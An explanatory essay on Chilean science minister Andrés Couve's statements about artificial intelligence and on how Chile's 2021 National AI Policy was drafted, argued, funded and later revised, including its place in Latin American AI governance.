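# Andrés Couve on artificial intelligence and Latin America's place in it

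## Who is Andrés Couve, and which statements on AI are Couve's own?

Andrés Couve Correa is a Chilean cell biologist and neuroscientist who was the first head of Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia), from December 2018 to March 2022. In October 2021 Couve presented the country's first National AI Policy, a ten-year strategy. At the launch, Couve argued that Chile should build its own capacity to develop AI, and that a debate led from the northern hemisphere lacked the south's perspective.

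Couve has few recorded statements on AI, and they are easy to confuse with the far larger body of official text, most of which other people wrote. An account of Couve's views therefore has to start with who wrote or said what, which depends on how the policy came about.

### From the laboratory to the ministry

Couve earned a first degree in biological sciences at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile and a doctorate in cell biology at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, then did postdoctoral research at University College London. *Exministro de Ciencia dictará clase magistral en la UACh*, a lecture notice from Universidad Austral de Chile, describes Couve's research field as the relation between the structure of neurons and their function. Between 2012 and 2018, Couve was a full professor of neuroscience at the University of Chile and directed the Biomedical Neuroscience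 Institute.

Couve was interested in policy and industry before becoming minister. *Andrés Oscar Couve Correa*, a profile on the site of the state research funder ANID, lists a place on a presidential committee for science in 2015 and a 2017 prize from the industry federation SOFOFA for connecting science and industry. The Santiago Times reported that Couve had taken an active part in the discussion about creating the science ministry. The law establishing it appeared in August 2018. According to the Ministerio de Ciencia's annual report for 2019, President Sebastián Piñera appointed Couve as minister and Carolina Torrealba as undersecretary in December 2018.

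None of these degrees or posts was in computer science, so Couve is better read as an informed outsider on AI itself, though he has long experience with how a small country might organise its research. After leaving office he returned to the University of Chile, to the faculties of medicine and of government, and became a director at Idemax, a business consultancy. In 2024 he published *La liebre y el compás*, a book on the value of science in society.

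Before AI became a ministry task, Couve explained what science was for in a short text from the ministry's beginnings. *Andrés Couve, Minister of Science, Technology, Innovation and Knowledge* argues that knowledge has to stand at the centre of the country's model of development. Couve wrote that creating a ministry was a great first step, but that anyone who expected it to solve Chile's development problems by itself would be disappointed, because the country's attitude to science had to change as well. The ministry's first task was to inspire, and its next was to link research with companies, schools and cultural life.

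The sharpest passage is about public money. In Couve's view, scientists who do not like to talk about the usefulness of research should think again, because anyone unprepared to do so is unprepared to receive funds that belong to all Chileans. Couve was asking scientists to be clear about why they do their work, not to make it pay its way. Couve's own laboratory had produced no patents or jobs, and Couve had always felt comfortable spending public funds there.

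This text is probably a safe guide to Couve's general argument, but not to the exact phrasing. The copy is in English, on the site of a consultancy called Blueberries Consulting, and gives no date or occasion. It reads like an address, but nothing identifies it as a speech. The translation is rough. A note at the end calls Couve the "prime minister" of science, evidently from the Spanish for "first minister". The same note gives Couve's age as 49, as The Santiago Times did when reporting the appointment, which suggests the text dates from the first months of the job.

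The text refers only to a "revolution that we are living" and never mentions AI, so it cannot count as evidence of an early view on AI. It does provide the framework into which AI later fitted. At the policy's launch in 2021, Semanario Local reported, Couve said the policy showed that the ministry steers the country's development through knowledge and does not only fund research.

### How AI reached the ministry's agenda

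Pressure for a national plan came first from academics. In *Países se alinean hacia la inteligencia artificial*, an El Mercurio article of 9 June 2019, researchers complained that Chile was falling behind countries that already had a strategy. José Rodríguez, a winner of the national prize for applied science, said that Chile had the people it needed but lacked a plan with measurable goals. Juan Velásquez, an engineering professor at the University of Chile, was already working with other experts on a proposal to the government, under the Senate's commission on future challenges. The interviewees agreed that the new ministry would play a key role, but the article does not mention Couve.

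During the first half of 2019, MinCiencia, the economy ministry and the General Secretariat of the Presidency compared the AI strategies that other countries had published. They also surveyed the Chilean state and found more than 30 AI projects in public services, some running and others still being designed. MinCiencia was barely in place at this point, and its undersecretariat, the administrative arm, did not legally exist until 1 October.

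The two versions of the policy differ on who presented the comparison to President Piñera. The consultation draft, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, says that Couve did so in person. The final text, published in the official gazette as Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), says that the ministry did. Both say that Piñera then asked the ministry for a policy and an action plan.

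The request dates from August 2019. Chile gave that date in its reply to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO)'s *Cuestionario sobre las políticas de inteligencia artificial* (2020). *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the Ministerio de Ciencia's report on the public consultation, repeats it. Couve gave the same date on launch day, in El Mercurio's *Chile da a conocer su primera política de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), and added that Piñera had wanted a participatory policy that took account of universities, the private sector and the regions. All three statements come from the government, so their agreement is not quite independent confirmation, but nothing contradicts them.

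In September 2019, Couve convened a committee of experts to help with the base document, and the Senate commission delivered its own report, Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019), with a subtitle about the urgency of developing a strategy. Senator Guido Girardi chaired the commission and Rodríguez coordinated its technical committee. According to AC3E's *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a notice from a research centre whose members took part, about a hundred experts had worked on the matter for seven months. That puts the start of the Senate's work around February, half a year before Piñera's request. Couve's ministry carried the policy through, but the idea came from more than one source.

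The official accounts differ on the size of the expert committee. In the draft, Couve convenes ten experts and then adds two academics who had led the Senate report, whereas in the decree the ministry convenes twelve experts and the same two academics join them. The draft lists twelve names in all, so its count must be right. The two academics were most likely Rodríguez and Velásquez, whom El Mercurio's *Científicos analizan el tsunami cultural que depara la inteligencia artificial* (2019) described on 22 September as invited participants.

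In early 2020 the government still planned to launch the policy that year but warned that the pandemic might interfere, which it did. After workshops and online seminars, the ministry opened the draft to public comment from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021 and received 209 responses. Before the decree, the drafters rewrote the general objective, merged six guiding principles into four and moved the end date from 2030 to 2031.

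The policy could be dated to any of three days in 2021. Decree number 20, which approves it, is dated 20 September, about three months after a committee of ministers agreed to put the policy to the president. Couve presented it to the public on Thursday 28 October at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago, and the official gazette published the decree on 3 December. A later government revised the policy by a decree of 11 April 2024, which the gazette published the following January as Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025). Couve had been out of office for two years when the policy was revised, so the revised text does not indicate Couve's views.

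The 2021 policy fills 36 pages of the gazette and has three parts. The drafters took this structure from their comparison of foreign strategies, and it was already in place when Chile answered the WIPO questionnaire. The first part, on enabling factors, covers the trained people, computing and network infrastructure, and data that AI needs. The second, on development and adoption, covers those who create, supply and use AI in universities, companies, the state and civil society. The third covers ethics, law and social effects, including privacy, intellectual property, gender and jobs. Each part has objectives and priority actions for a ten-year period ending in 2031, by which time the government hoped to lead Latin America and the Caribbean in AI. The accompanying Action Plan contains 185 initiatives and, according to Semanario Local, 26 billion pesos of public investment. Couve told El Mercurio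 that some of the initiatives were recommendations and others were already under way.

### Three kinds of source

The evidence for Couve's views consists of words that Couve signed or spoke, texts that the ministry issued during Couve's term, and statements by colleagues. The ministry's management report for 2021, Subsecretaría de Ciencia's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2021*, contains all three. It opens with a letter signed by Couve, continues with a summary signed by Torrealba, and later describes the AI policy in an unsigned passage. Couve mentions the policy once, in a list of long-term plans that the ministry had drawn up with public participation. Couve ends the letter by saying that the ministry must now become a central gear in the engine of Chile's development, which is close to the argument of the early text. Torrealba counts the policy among the year's achievements and lists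 its action plan as a task for 2022. Neither Couve nor Torrealba makes an argument about AI in these texts.

Couve's quoted words are the best evidence available, though some are stronger evidence than others. Semanario Local quotes Couve at the launch on building the capacity to develop AI and use it responsibly, and the unsigned passage of the management report contains a nearly identical sentence. Ministry staff may well have prepared the statement. It still counts as Couve's position, because Couve stated it publicly as minister, but the wording is perhaps no more personal than that of the policy. The remarks in El Mercurio are looser and respond to a reporter's topics, including job losses, biased algorithms and the values that automated decisions ought to reflect. Although a journalist chose and trimmed them, they are closer to Couve thinking aloud about AI than anything in the official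 texts.

Ministry texts show what the government adopted and what Couve, as the responsible minister, was prepared to present and defend. They do not establish that he thought of a given argument or would have put it in those terms. The consultation draft names Couve and Torrealba at the front as the ministry's authorities, but it credits the writing and editing to the "Equipo Futuro", a team of six coordinated by José A. Guridi. In his letter, Couve describes a unit of the same name, whose purpose is to help the state anticipate change and to run strategic projects in areas such as data and astronomy. The final documents have similar credits. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* again lists Guridi as a coordinator and most of the same people as drafters. In a library copy of the policy's illustrated edition, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política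 Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), the table of contents lists no foreword by Couve. The edition's credits also include the expert committee and seventeen public bodies, from the defence ministry to the judiciary, so a sentence in the policy is weak evidence of what any one person believed.

Colleagues' statements are the easiest to misattribute to Couve because they often appear on the same page as his. In Semanario Local's account of the launch, Torrealba, not Couve, said that data should serve to close social gaps rather than widen them. Colleagues' statements also sometimes differed from the ministry's text. Aisén Etcheverry, then the director of ANID and a member of the expert committee, told El Mercurio that Chile needed 65,000 people working in AI. The policy gives that number as the yearly shortage of professionals in digital technologies as a whole, a much broader group.

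The remark most easily misattributed to Couve is Velásquez's warning about black boxes. El Mercurio printed it on launch day, with Velásquez saying that Chile must decide whether to go on buying technology it does not understand or to join in making it. This is the argument for which Couve's policy is best known, put more vividly than Couve put it. Velásquez had asked much the same question in the same newspaper in June 2019, before Piñera had requested a policy.

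## What was the case for Chile producing AI as well as using it?

Couve made the case in one sentence at the policy's launch in October 2021. In a statement printed by Semanario Local, he said the policy would let Chile promote capacity-building for AI's "desarrollo y uso responsable" (development and responsible use) and help citizens understand the technology's advantages and risks. He did not say how much AI Chile should make, or why it could not buy what it needed.

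Couve also claimed at the launch that the ministry steered development as well as funding research, which explains why a science ministry had taken on the task. A ministry that only funds research can let scientists choose their subjects, but to steer development it has to pick a technology early and build up people and equipment before companies ask for them, which is roughly what the AI policy proposed.

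Couve had held a broader version of this view since an early address, preserved in Blueberries Consulting's *Knowledge must be at the center of the development model*. He warned there that without a new attitude to science, Chile's way of doing things would change little from colonial times. That remark hardly amounts to a theory of technological dependence.

Couve did not give these reasons in his comments to El Mercurio on launch day either. The economic reasoning is in the ministry's documents, so the argument below is the ministry's and not necessarily Couve's.

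### How the ministry reasoned

In its consultation draft, Ministerio de Ciencia began with the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through many sectors of the economy. It then cited a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC, which forecast that AI would add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. The final policy gives the same forecast as a 14% rise in world GDP.

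Emerging countries would gain much less. According to both versions of the policy, Latin America and the Caribbean would receive only 5.4% of the increase in world GDP. The drafters seem to have misread this figure. In PwC's published regional breakdown, 5.4% is the amount by which AI would raise Latin America's own GDP, worth about half a trillion dollars. The region's share of the worldwide gain would be closer to 3%. The mistake does not weaken the ministry's argument, because a 5.4% rise is still far below the world average of 14%.

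They supported their argument with evidence that the region was badly prepared. A study for the Inter-American Development Bank had found gaps in digital infrastructure, education, patents and cybersecurity across the region's twelve best-placed countries. A 2020 index of how ready governments were for AI, compiled by Oxford Insights and a Canadian research funder, ranked Uruguay 42nd and Chile 47th, the two highest places in Latin America.

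According to the draft, several ministries concluded in 2019 that Chile needed a national policy to capture the benefits of AI, positioning itself "no solo como importadores" (not only as importers) but also as a participant in research and development.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a small gain to the need for production. That step follows only if the countries that make the technology keep most of what it earns, which the drafters did not argue in their case for a policy. They did offer some support elsewhere, in the decree, where the Ministerio de Ciencia held that AI could help emerging countries diversify their economies, make their industries more productive, and build up research that would lead to commercial applications. The first two benefits could come from imported systems, and only the last clearly requires Chile to be a producer.

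The ministry had a better answer to another doubt, about how a small country could compete. Chile has what the final policy calls natural laboratories, places whose geography gives scientists research opportunities that are hard to find elsewhere, such as the observatory sites of the northern desert and the approaches to Antarctica. The drafters hoped that the unique data gathered there would draw talent, institutions and investment to Chile. They added that a mediocre algorithm can match or beat an excellent one if it has more data to learn from. They also pointed to the Data Observatory, a public-private body that uses astronomy to train people and develop systems for analysing very large datasets.

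The argument from astronomy is probably the most convincing part of the case, because it rests on something that Chile has and most richer countries lack. It is also a narrow basis for an industry. Someone who learns to sort images of the night sky gains skills that a mine or a hospital could use, but the mine or hospital still has to hire that person, and it has no use for the astronomical data.

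### From the draft to the final policy

The phrase about importers is missing from the corresponding passage of the final policy. In the illustrated edition, the Ministerio de Ciencia still mentioned the 2019 diagnosis, but only as having shown that a national policy was needed. Public opposition is an unlikely reason for the cut, because 87% of those who answered the public consultation's question on the draft's general objective agreed with it, and that objective was to empower the country in both the use and development of AI systems.

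The idea itself survived the consultation. In its report on the consultation, published in the month of the launch, the Ministerio de Ciencia explained why the final policy deals with talent before infrastructure. The draft had put infrastructure first, and some respondents objected that this seemed to rank buying equipment above developing intellectual capacity in AI. The ministry agreed and moved talent to the top, arguing that trained people would let Chile become a provider of solutions "antes que consumidores de tecnología" (rather than consumers of technology). This is, if anything, a stronger claim than the draft's, which was only that Chile should not be solely an importer.

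The ambition also grew. The executive summary of the illustrated edition sets the goal of placing Chile above the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile, and making it the most advanced country in AI in Latin America and the Caribbean by 2031. The decree, which has no executive summary, is more cautious. It aims to reach and pass the OECD average "en el mediano plazo" (in the medium term) on various indicators, and to move towards regional leadership over the coming decade. Because the decree is the legal text, its wording is the better guide to what the government committed to.

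The draft already had separate objectives for research output and for the use of AI in industry and the state, each measured against the OECD average. The final policy turned these into a goal for the country as a whole. It also slightly weakened one target: the number of people with master's degrees and doctorates in AI now had to equal or exceed the OECD average, where the draft had required it to exceed that average.

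Chile only had to overtake Uruguay on the 2020 readiness index to meet one half of the goal, being first in the region. The other half, reaching the OECD average, was much harder. By the policy's own figures, Chile had about one person working in research and development for every thousand workers, an eighth of the OECD average.

Some of the supporting numbers also changed between the versions, in ways that make them harder to trust. In the draft, the ministry cited an Inter-American Development Bank estimate that AI could raise Chile's growth rate by one percentage point by 2035. In the final policy, the gain is one point "por cada 3 puntos de crecimiento" (for every three points of growth). If the bank assumed that Chile would grow by 3% a year without AI, both wordings can describe a rise to 4%, and the drafters may only have been trying to include the starting point. But if growth without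 AI were 1.5%, the later wording would mean a gain of half a point and the earlier one a full point. The final text also relies more on the estimate, using it as evidence that the country's future growth depends on AI.

The estimated shortage of digital professionals changed much more, from about 5,000 a year in the draft to 65,000 in the final policy. Both credit the figure to the same training programme, Talento Digital. A shortage thirteen times as large would call for a very different training effort, yet the policy does not explain the change where it gives the new figure.

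### Measures and money

The Action Plan groups its 185 initiatives under 70 priority actions. For producing AI, the most important are those that train researchers and keep them in Chile. A 2020 government pilot had set aside some of the state's scholarships for doctorates abroad for AI and related technologies. The plan continued this and added a review of what scholarship holders owe the state. They had usually been expected to return to Chile, and the ministry wanted to consider whether they could also meet their obligation by building international networks or starting companies. Other initiatives would place people with doctorates in technology companies. One would give computer science its own evaluation group at FONDECYT, the state research fund, because the existing evaluation process did not follow the field's international standards and made Chilean research less competitive.

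The infrastructure measures were meant to make Chile a hub for the southern hemisphere. They included faster 5G mobile networks, more fibre-optic cable in the far north and south, a digital link between Asia and Latin America, and more domestic capacity to store and process data. Chile would offer the radio frequencies for 5G through four public tenders, so private operators would presumably pay most of the cost of the networks.

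Much of the plan was still only proposed. The Ministerio de Ciencia document lists a status for each initiative, and "recommendation" means that people who helped draft the policy had proposed the measure but the agency responsible had not confirmed it. Of the 35 initiatives on talent, 23 were recommendations, ten were under way and two were complete. Those under way included free courses in electronic commerce for small businesses, which are far removed from AI research.

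The plan's 26 billion pesos of public investment came to some 32 million dollars at roughly 800 pesos to the dollar, about the rate at the time of the launch. That was an average of 175,000 dollars for each initiative, or little more than three million dollars a year in total if the sum was meant to cover the full ten years. Garip's *Chile Has Bold Tech Ambitions* described a supercomputing project in the Atacama Desert with a budget of 10 million dollars; the plan's whole investment would have paid for about three of those. Alternatively, it would have paid for about 160 people to do doctorates abroad, if each doctorate cost 50,000 dollars a year for four years.

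The total may leave out spending that other ministries were making anyway, and a few dozen good researchers can matter a great deal in a small country. Some of the measures also went ahead. The government's revised policy (Diario Oficial, 2025) lists the AI doctoral scholarships, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and a smaller research group called FAIR among the measures carried out since 2021. Still, Chile had so few researchers that a sum of this size could start a research community but could hardly bring the country up to the OECD average.

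Couve's claim that the ministry steered development also looks optimistic in hindsight. Duran (2025), writing as head of CENIA about the use of AI in Chilean science, found that Chile had still not set national priorities and that its universities might be working separately.

### Would faster adoption have served Chile better?

The ministry's numbers could all be correct without showing that Chile should produce AI as well as use it. If AI is useful in every sector, most of the benefit should go to the companies and public services that use it, wherever the systems come from. A region that expects a small gain might then do best to spend its limited money on helping them buy and apply foreign systems quickly. The PwC forecast does not settle the matter, because the policy attributes the gain to both the development and the adoption of AI without giving the share from each.

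Later figures suggest that AI adoption in Chile was still limited. Aisén Etcheverry, by then science minister, said in May 2024 that 24% of Chile's smallest companies, 30% of small and medium-sized ones and 35% of large ones were incorporating AI, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026 ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024). "Incorporating" could cover uses ranging from a chatbot in the sales office to automated control of a plant. Even by this broad measure, about two thirds of large companies were not yet using AI.

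The ministry also considered adoption. The policy has separate objectives for industry and for the state, and much of the training in the plan would help users as much as developers. This suggests one argument for producing AI, that to choose a system, fit it to its own data and notice when it fails, a company needs people who understand AI. That is a good argument for training, but a country could have many such people and build no AI systems of its own.

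Etcheverry later gave a better argument for producing AI. Mozur (2025), in a New York Times report on Chile's efforts to join the AI boom, quoted the former minister as saying that a country loses when it can no longer understand how its machine works, or build one itself. Velásquez had made much the same point about black boxes in 2021. On this view, the purpose of production is to preserve a skill, which is worth having even if the local system is worse than the imported one. People who have built a system can judge what foreign suppliers offer and have an alternative if the terms become bad. Because the argument is about dependence on suppliers, its strength rests on how likely one thinks they are to raise prices, withdraw a service or sell something that works badly in Chile, rather than on the growth forecasts.

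Those who helped write the policy seem to have kept thinking in these terms. Álvaro Soto, a member of its expert committee who became director of CENIA, discussed in an interview how Latin America could become an actor in AI and not just an observer, according to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Producing AI has also become less of an all-or-nothing choice. When the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology shares to fall in January 2025, David Laroze, the physicist who leads the Atacama supercomputing project, told Garip that the spread of such language models would help Chileans to learn and improve. A country that can adapt a model made elsewhere does not have to pay for every stage of development. It has less reason to make everything at home, but it still needs researchers and computers, so the case for the doctoral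 scholarships remains fairly strong.

In the consultation, the ministry proposed a measure meant to serve both aims. It would modernise public purchasing and give the state an incentive to acquire AI systems developed in Chile. Each ministry that adopted AI would then also be a customer for a local producer, and young companies often need a first large customer more than they need a grant. But a hospital obliged to favour a local product may get a worse one, or get it later. The measure makes most sense where foreign suppliers have little to offer, for instance in systems that depend on Chilean law or on records that only the Chilean state holds.

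### Do data centres make a country a producer?

Chile could meet the plan's target for storage and processing without producing any AI. A foreign company can build a data centre near Santiago, fill it with imported chips and use it to run models that its engineers trained in California. Chile supplies the land, electricity, water and cable connections. Hosting that data centre would not make Chile a producer, if a producer is a country that does AI research and builds AI systems.

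The policy classifies infrastructure as an enabling factor, not as development, and its drafters acknowledged that private companies held the main capacity in this field.

Later officials made larger claims. A piece in Semanario Local, written from the government's side after it sent an AI bill to Congress, puts the number of data centres in Chile at 22 and includes a promise to triple it while taking care over water use. The stated reason is that more data centres bring in foreign investment and strengthen research.

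The investment is plausible, but its benefit to research depends on who may use the machines and at what price. If a Chilean university has to pay the same as any other customer, it gains little from a nearby data centre beyond a faster connection and perhaps some jobs for its graduates. In its draft policy, the ministry suggested that countries in the region tendering for shared infrastructure could require the winning companies to contribute to local science and technology, and the final policy kept the idea. A foreign-owned data centre would help Chile produce AI if its owner had to set aside computing time for researchers or pay for doctoral students.

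This is the best defence of the infrastructure measures, but it depends on the state imposing such terms. In 2025, as the number of data centres grew, Duran said Chilean scientists still lacked infrastructure, funding and skills for working with AI.

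## What did Couve say about inclusion, risk and the region's voice in AI governance?

Nearly all of Couve's recorded remarks on the risks of AI and the rules for it date from the launch of the National AI Policy on 28 October 2021. In the most general of them, published in El Mercurio, he said that AI was going to make decisions and that these had to reflect "los valores y la idiosincrasia del país" (the values and particular character of the country). He gave a similar reason for wanting a southern view in a debate led by the north, saying it would bring in Chile's own culture.

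Couve gave no example, but one might be a foreign company that builds a system for ranking hospital patients. The company has to decide how much a patient's age should count, and Chileans might decide differently. Couve also did not say who would determine the country's values. His remark is in some tension with the policy itself, which commits Chile to international principles meant to apply everywhere.

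Couve said citizens saw job losses as one of the greatest dangers, so the ministry would work with the labour and economy ministries and Corfo, the state development agency, on training courses, new businesses and certificates for AI skills. The policy also covered ways to avoid bias in algorithms. It called for algorithms to be transparent and their decisions explainable, for Congress to speed up a new data protection law, and for a specialised agency to enforce that law.

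Couve said less about sharing the benefits of AI. In the statement that Semanario Local printed, he said he hoped the policy would help citizens understand AI's advantages and risks. That is a hope about public knowledge, not about the distribution of income or services. Torrealba made the launch-day remark about closing social gaps.

No first-hand source seems to record Couve speaking about AI at a UNESCO, OECD or UN meeting. The programme for UNESCO's regional forum on AI in São Paulo in December 2019 listed José Antonio Guridi, an adviser to Couve, as Chile's speaker on public policy, on a panel with Brazil's science minister. Couve's ministry was therefore in these discussions early, but anything Guridi said there cannot be taken as Couve's view.

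### What "inclusive AI" means in the policy

Inclusive AI was one of six principles in the consultation draft. The Ministerio de Ciencia defined it as AI that does not discriminate arbitrarily and is not used to harm any group. The drafters gave special weight to gender and asked that AI narrow existing gaps. Torrealba's sentence at the launch was close to this wording.

They also singled out children and adolescents, who often have no say when adults develop new technology. Following UNICEF guidance, the draft approached their interests through protection, provision and participation. A school system that used AI would have to keep pupils safe from it, give them access to its benefits and let them help shape it.

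In the illustrated edition of the final policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia added sexual diversity, indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and the most vulnerable sectors of the economy to the list. It also replaced this principle's ban on arbitrary discrimination with a ban on discrimination based on protected categories.

The new wording could change how a lending model that turns down more women is judged. If the rule forbids only arbitrary distinctions, a bank can defend the model by pointing to women's lower recorded incomes. A rule that protects categories such as sex first requires establishing whether sex influenced the decision. Neither version fully settles what to do about a model that isn't given an applicant's sex but infers it from something else, such as a history of part-time work. Under the policy, developers should address this by knowing what biases their data contain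 and treating them properly.

Inclusion also has a political meaning in the final text. The drafters argued that experts cannot deal with AI alone because it affects all of society, and that the state should use open deliberation to draw on what the public knows and feels. They also promised separate strategies for different parts of the country.

### Who took part in preparing it

The government first meant to launch the policy in April 2020. According to the OECD's database of national AI policies (OECD, 2025), protests in Chile and then the pandemic delayed it, and the database links the extra time to a broad participation process. The ministry published a tentative table of contents and invited anyone to contribute. About 1,300 people did so in 70 self-organised groups. Another 400 attended 69 working groups across the regions, and the ministry held 15 online seminars. In the draft, the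 ministry called this effort unprecedented among the world's AI strategies.

At the launch, Semanario Local reported more than 8,000 participants, and the decree signed by Piñera and Couve gives the same figure. But the Ministerio de Ciencia counted more than 7,000 in its report on the consultation, published that month.

The difference comes from the seminars. The body of the decree gives their attendance as 5,300, which together with the 1,300 and the 400 makes exactly 7,000. The illustrated edition also gives 5,300 in its summary, but its main text has 6,600, which would bring the total to 8,300. The 6,600 may be a mistake, since it is also the sum of the 5,300 people at the seminars and the 1,300 in the self-organised groups. If so, the total of 8,000 counts the 1,300 twice. The ministry may instead have recounted the seminar audience and found it larger.

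The safer figure is therefore about 7,000, plus the 209 people who answered the written consultation on the draft. Even the 7,000 is probably a count of attendances, so a person who joined three seminars would be counted three times.

The early stages reached a fairly mixed public. Civil society made up 36% of the self-organised groups, slightly more than industry and well ahead of the universities. The 28 seminar speakers were evenly split between women and men. One seminar, which Mediabanco announced in June 2020, was about gender. It discussed a UNESCO report on voice assistants whose makers had described their female voices as helpful or submissive.

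The written consultation was much narrower. Men gave 71% of the responses and women 21%, and 87% of respondents had completed a university degree. Only about two people had finished a technical education, although technical institutions had 44% of undergraduate enrolments in 2017, according to the policy. About five respondents were under 18. Half of all respondents lived in the Santiago region, a little above its share of the population. Nobody answered from Maule, O'Higgins or Antofagasta, even though Antofagasta has some of the observatories the ministry used to make its case for Chile's natural laboratories.

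This small, highly educated group still influenced the policy. The ministry described the rewritten principle, which lists more groups, as a response to the consultation. Respondents evidently argued for people who were not among them, which is better than ignoring those people but a weaker kind of inclusion than the policy describes.

### The risks in view, and those that came later

Most of the dangers described in the draft come from data. The drafters warned of biased data and of "data envenenada" (poisoned data), which someone has corrupted so that a system learns the wrong lesson. For example, if criminals marked their own transactions as honest in a fraud detector's training records, the detector would learn to let similar transactions through. To prevent this, the draft called for checks on the quality and security of training data, especially personal data, and for protection of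 the algorithms themselves.

The corresponding passage of the final policy drops the word "poisoned" but keeps the concern about data that could lead to discrimination. It adds that attacks on critical algorithms could compromise national security. The final text also calls for retraining workers whom machines might replace, partly through the technical institutions, which is the same remedy Couve proposed to El Mercurio.

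The draft said little about far more capable AI. It distinguished narrow AI, built for one specific problem, from general AI, which would match the versatility of the human mind and which it called "lejano o hipotético" (distant or hypothetical). The drafters cited the OECD for this, and it was an ordinary view in 2020. The introduction to the final policy omits the distinction.

Events since then have undermined that judgement. The Ministerio de Ciencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, a report for the incoming government, describes a significant acceleration from 2022, as generative AI tools, which produce text and images, came into mass use. As of late 2026, AI that matches people across many kinds of work no longer looks remote, and the Chilean policy runs until 2031.

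More immediate problems had already exposed gaps in the policy. The same officials recalled that generative AI had brought sexualised images of children, faked videos and impersonation, and that the state had not been ready to respond. The 2021 policy set out principles, but public services had no common instructions for judging a system's risks before buying it until they received official guidance in 2024.

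The criticism is largely fair, although an outgoing government has an interest in stressing the problems it inherited and then fixed. The policy named children as a group to protect, but a school or police force could not know from that alone what to do about a fabricated image.

### Open or closed data in the pandemic

Couve's clearest position on data governance concerns pandemic data rather than AI as such. In an interview after leaving office, he recalled that some in the government wanted to keep the data for internal use, while he, as science minister, supported making them completely open so that everyone worked from the same set and could compare conclusions, check them and reproduce the models.

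This is a scientist's argument for openness. If only the government can see the data behind a forecast of hospital beds, outsiders cannot tell whether a mistaken forecast came from a poor model or poor data, and the mistake may take longer to correct. The same reasoning would apply to an algorithm that assigns social benefits, and it fits Couve's launch-day remark about transparent algorithms, though he does not seem to have connected the two.

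Couve's account gives only one side of the dispute. Health records can identify people, particularly in a small town with only a few cases, so officials who preferred closed data may have had better reasons than secrecy. Couve did not explain how complete openness would work for such records. A strong data protection law, which the policy called for, could help reconcile openness with privacy by specifying which data the state may publish and in what form.

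Chile made extensive use of data in the pandemic. Researchers, a private company with telephone data and the government worked together to forecast the need for critical-care beds and evaluate quarantines and vaccines. By one estimate, these tools saved more than 200 million dollars and prevented over 65,000 infections and at least 2,800 deaths. The interviewer, not Couve, gave this estimate and didn't say who had made it. It most likely comes from the project's partners, who won the 2022 Franz Edelman Award, an international prize for applied analytics.

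If the figures are right, they support the use of data by a government that works with researchers. They do not show that open data worked better than closed data would have, because the partners could have built many of the same tools under a private agreement.

### Why the policy wanted a regional voice

The policy contains a fuller version of Couve's one-sentence complaint about the northern hemisphere. Citing two international surveys of ethical principles for AI, the Ministerio de Ciencia wrote that Latin America and the Caribbean had taken little part in discussing the technology's responsible use, governance and ethics. It added that the region's level of development and debate differed from the north's. It concluded that emerging countries urgently needed to join international talks while working on their own principles.

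The drafters wrote that those who organise the talks should also make an active effort to bring emerging countries in. This is sensible, because an open invitation is of limited use to a government with two or three officials who know the subject. The policy did not specify what this effort should involve, such as paid travel or reserved seats.

Chile already showed signs of taking part in AI governance. It had adhered to the OECD's AI principles, which cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, security and accountability. Since 2020, it had also sat on an advisory committee on AI under the UN Secretary-General's plan for digital cooperation. According to the policy, committee members proposed projects and shared experience, so the seat gave Chile contacts more than power over rules.

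In the OECD example, Chile was a member and so had a say that most of its neighbours lacked. That made it a plausible go-between, but hardly a typical case of a southern country being excluded.

The policy also states, in its principle on globalised AI, that the worldwide debate on ethics may conflict with local realities and that Chile will follow its own path, not necessarily that of the northern countries. This is the closest the policy comes to Couve's remark about national values. In the consultation, the principle was the least popular of the six, though 81% of respondents agreed with the draft version. The ministry then added more about local needs.

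### From the Santiago Declaration to the AI bill

The regional argument won wider support under the next government. Ministers and senior officials from the region met in Chile on 23 and 24 October 2023 and adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe. Twenty countries signed it, according to *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*, by the state investment agency InvestChile. The signatories stated that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the global governance of technology. They also wanted the region's cultures to shape the AI made for it, and its people to take part in research and not only supply raw data or low-value labelling work.

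Much of this resembles what Couve had said two years earlier, but the footnotes cite other sources. The signatories took the complaint about representation from the UN Secretary-General's plan for digital cooperation, under which Chile had its advisory seat. The passage on culture and research comes from a declaration issued in Montevideo in March 2023. The declaration does not mention Couve, and Etcheverry hosted the meeting.

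La Región Hoy, reporting on the summit, attributed Chile's standing in the region partly to the AI policy the country has had since 2021. That policy, which Couve presented, may therefore have helped Chile host the meeting, regardless of who deserves credit for the ideas.

The summit also set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare a regional intergovernmental council on AI. A second summit, held in Montevideo in October 2024, produced another declaration and a regional roadmap. The roadmap covers regulation, talent, vulnerable groups and the environment, according to Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*.

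The Ministerio de Ciencia updated Chile's AI policy in 2024, concentrating on governance and ethics. Its online consultation drew 640 people, three times as many as in 2021. Under the new text, people should be able to control and supervise AI systems adequately. The text also cites the Santiago Declaration as a step towards a common voice for Latin America and the Caribbean. Couve had spoken of the south's view and Chile's values, but he did not propose in his launch-day remarks that the region negotiate together.

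The government sent Congress an AI bill on 7 May 2024 and merged it with one that members of the lower house had introduced the year before. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and requires labels on certain artificially generated content. It passed its first vote in the full lower house in 2025 by 63 to 47, with six abstentions. The government removed an article that paid for a single new post in the ministry after the finance committee recommended rejecting it.

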